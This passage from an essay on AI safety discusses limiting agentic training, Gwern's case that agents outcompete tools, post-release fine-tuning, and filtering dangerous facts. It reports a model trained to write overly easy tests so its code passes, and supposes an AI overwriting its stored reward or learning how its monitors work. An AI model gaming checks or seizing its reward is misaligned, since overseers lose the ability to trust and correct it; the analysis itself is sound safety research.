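The developer could measure the spillover by testing the model on forbidden tasks before and after training it on permitted ones. A low score afterwards would be only mildly reassuring, since Qu's Gemma model solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning and nearly half after it. The developer should therefore also check how quickly the model learns a forbidden task when allowed to practise it.

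A developer who forbids certain training tasks loses whatever those tasks were worth. Software repair is among the most valuable things a model can practise, so forbidding it would mean losing a major product. But permitting it would give the model excellent general practice at planning, because software repair rewards diagnosis, patience and preparation, which are useful in most other plans too.

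### The pressure to train agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of restraint won't last. A tool here means an AI that only answers questions and leaves people to act, while an agent acts for itself.

Part of the case for letting AI act without human approval is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Customers also mostly want the result and accept advice as a substitute, as when someone who wants to reach a destination uses a map program for directions.

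Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a hard case. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so it should never do worse than one if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

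Much of this evidence concerns abilities that a model can learn without being rewarded for changing the world. Gwern counts attention, the mechanism that weights some parts of a network's input more than others, as a kind of action, but language models learn it from ordinary next-token prediction. Bengio and colleagues answer the competitive argument in a similar way. Their scaffold may search databases and run code, as long as the Predictor uses the results only to answer the current question more accurately and isn't rewarded for any wider effects.

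AlphaGo is harder to dismiss, but the reward in Go is exactly what the designers want. When the reward differs from what they want, training on outcomes can make a product worse. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which was rewarded for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. The setting was artificial, and the team had told the model that it was a bad programmer so that there was something to improve.

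Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern cites as the opposing view, holds that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. So far Gwern's prediction that agents will win has done better, at least for language models, whose developers have added more and more training on tasks that require action. Gwern's argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. A hospital or a power company may prefer a slower system that explains its proposals, and laws could reduce the advantage of being reckless.

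### Training added after release

Even if a developer limits its own use of reinforcement learning, anyone with the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training produces) and enough computing power can add more, with any reward and any tasks. This can take few training examples. Wu and colleagues' largest trip-planning model went from almost no successes to succeeding more than half the time with about 2,200 demonstrations and practice requests.

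The limits on training are easier to undo than a good biology filter, which an attacker needs specialist text to reverse. To make up for missing practice, anyone with the weights needs only tasks and a program to score them, and both are easy to get for software.

The same is true of Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety argument no longer applies once someone trains the Predictor on feedback from its own actions. The Predictor would also lose its built-in caution if a user ran it without the scaffold.

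Keeping the weights private avoids most of this, as long as the developer also controls any fine-tuning it sells to customers. The weights can still leak, and outsiders can still connect the model to their own scaffold. But a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, and the developer can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access.

### Facts a planner would need

Even a very good planner can't carry out a plan that depends on a fact it has no way to find out. It could order equipment, schedule the work and prepare for delays, and still not know which mutation makes a virus spread more easily. Finding this out by experiment would take a laboratory, time and probably the help of people who might ask questions. Filtering is useful for facts like this, which are hard to work out by reasoning or discover by experiment. Decision theory is a poor candidate for filtering because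 a strong model can derive much of it and practise the rest.

Some facts about the model's own situation may also qualify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers an AI that might seize control of its own reward, for example by overwriting the computer memory where the reward is stored. If the AI had never done this in training, it would need a good understanding of computing and machine learning to foresee that this would work. Withholding all of that knowledge would make the model less useful to AI companies, which particularly want models that can do AI research. A narrower filter could cover how a particular company monitors its models, which tests it runs and where it keeps the logs.

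Many of those details have never been published, so the main task is to keep them out of the training text. Mid-training text often includes transcripts of agents at work, and an agent working on a company's own systems may well record how its monitors operate. A developer would have to check those transcripts as carefully as the web pages. It would also have to keep the same facts out of the files and search results available to the finished model, because a filter on the training text doesn't stop a model from using what it reads later.
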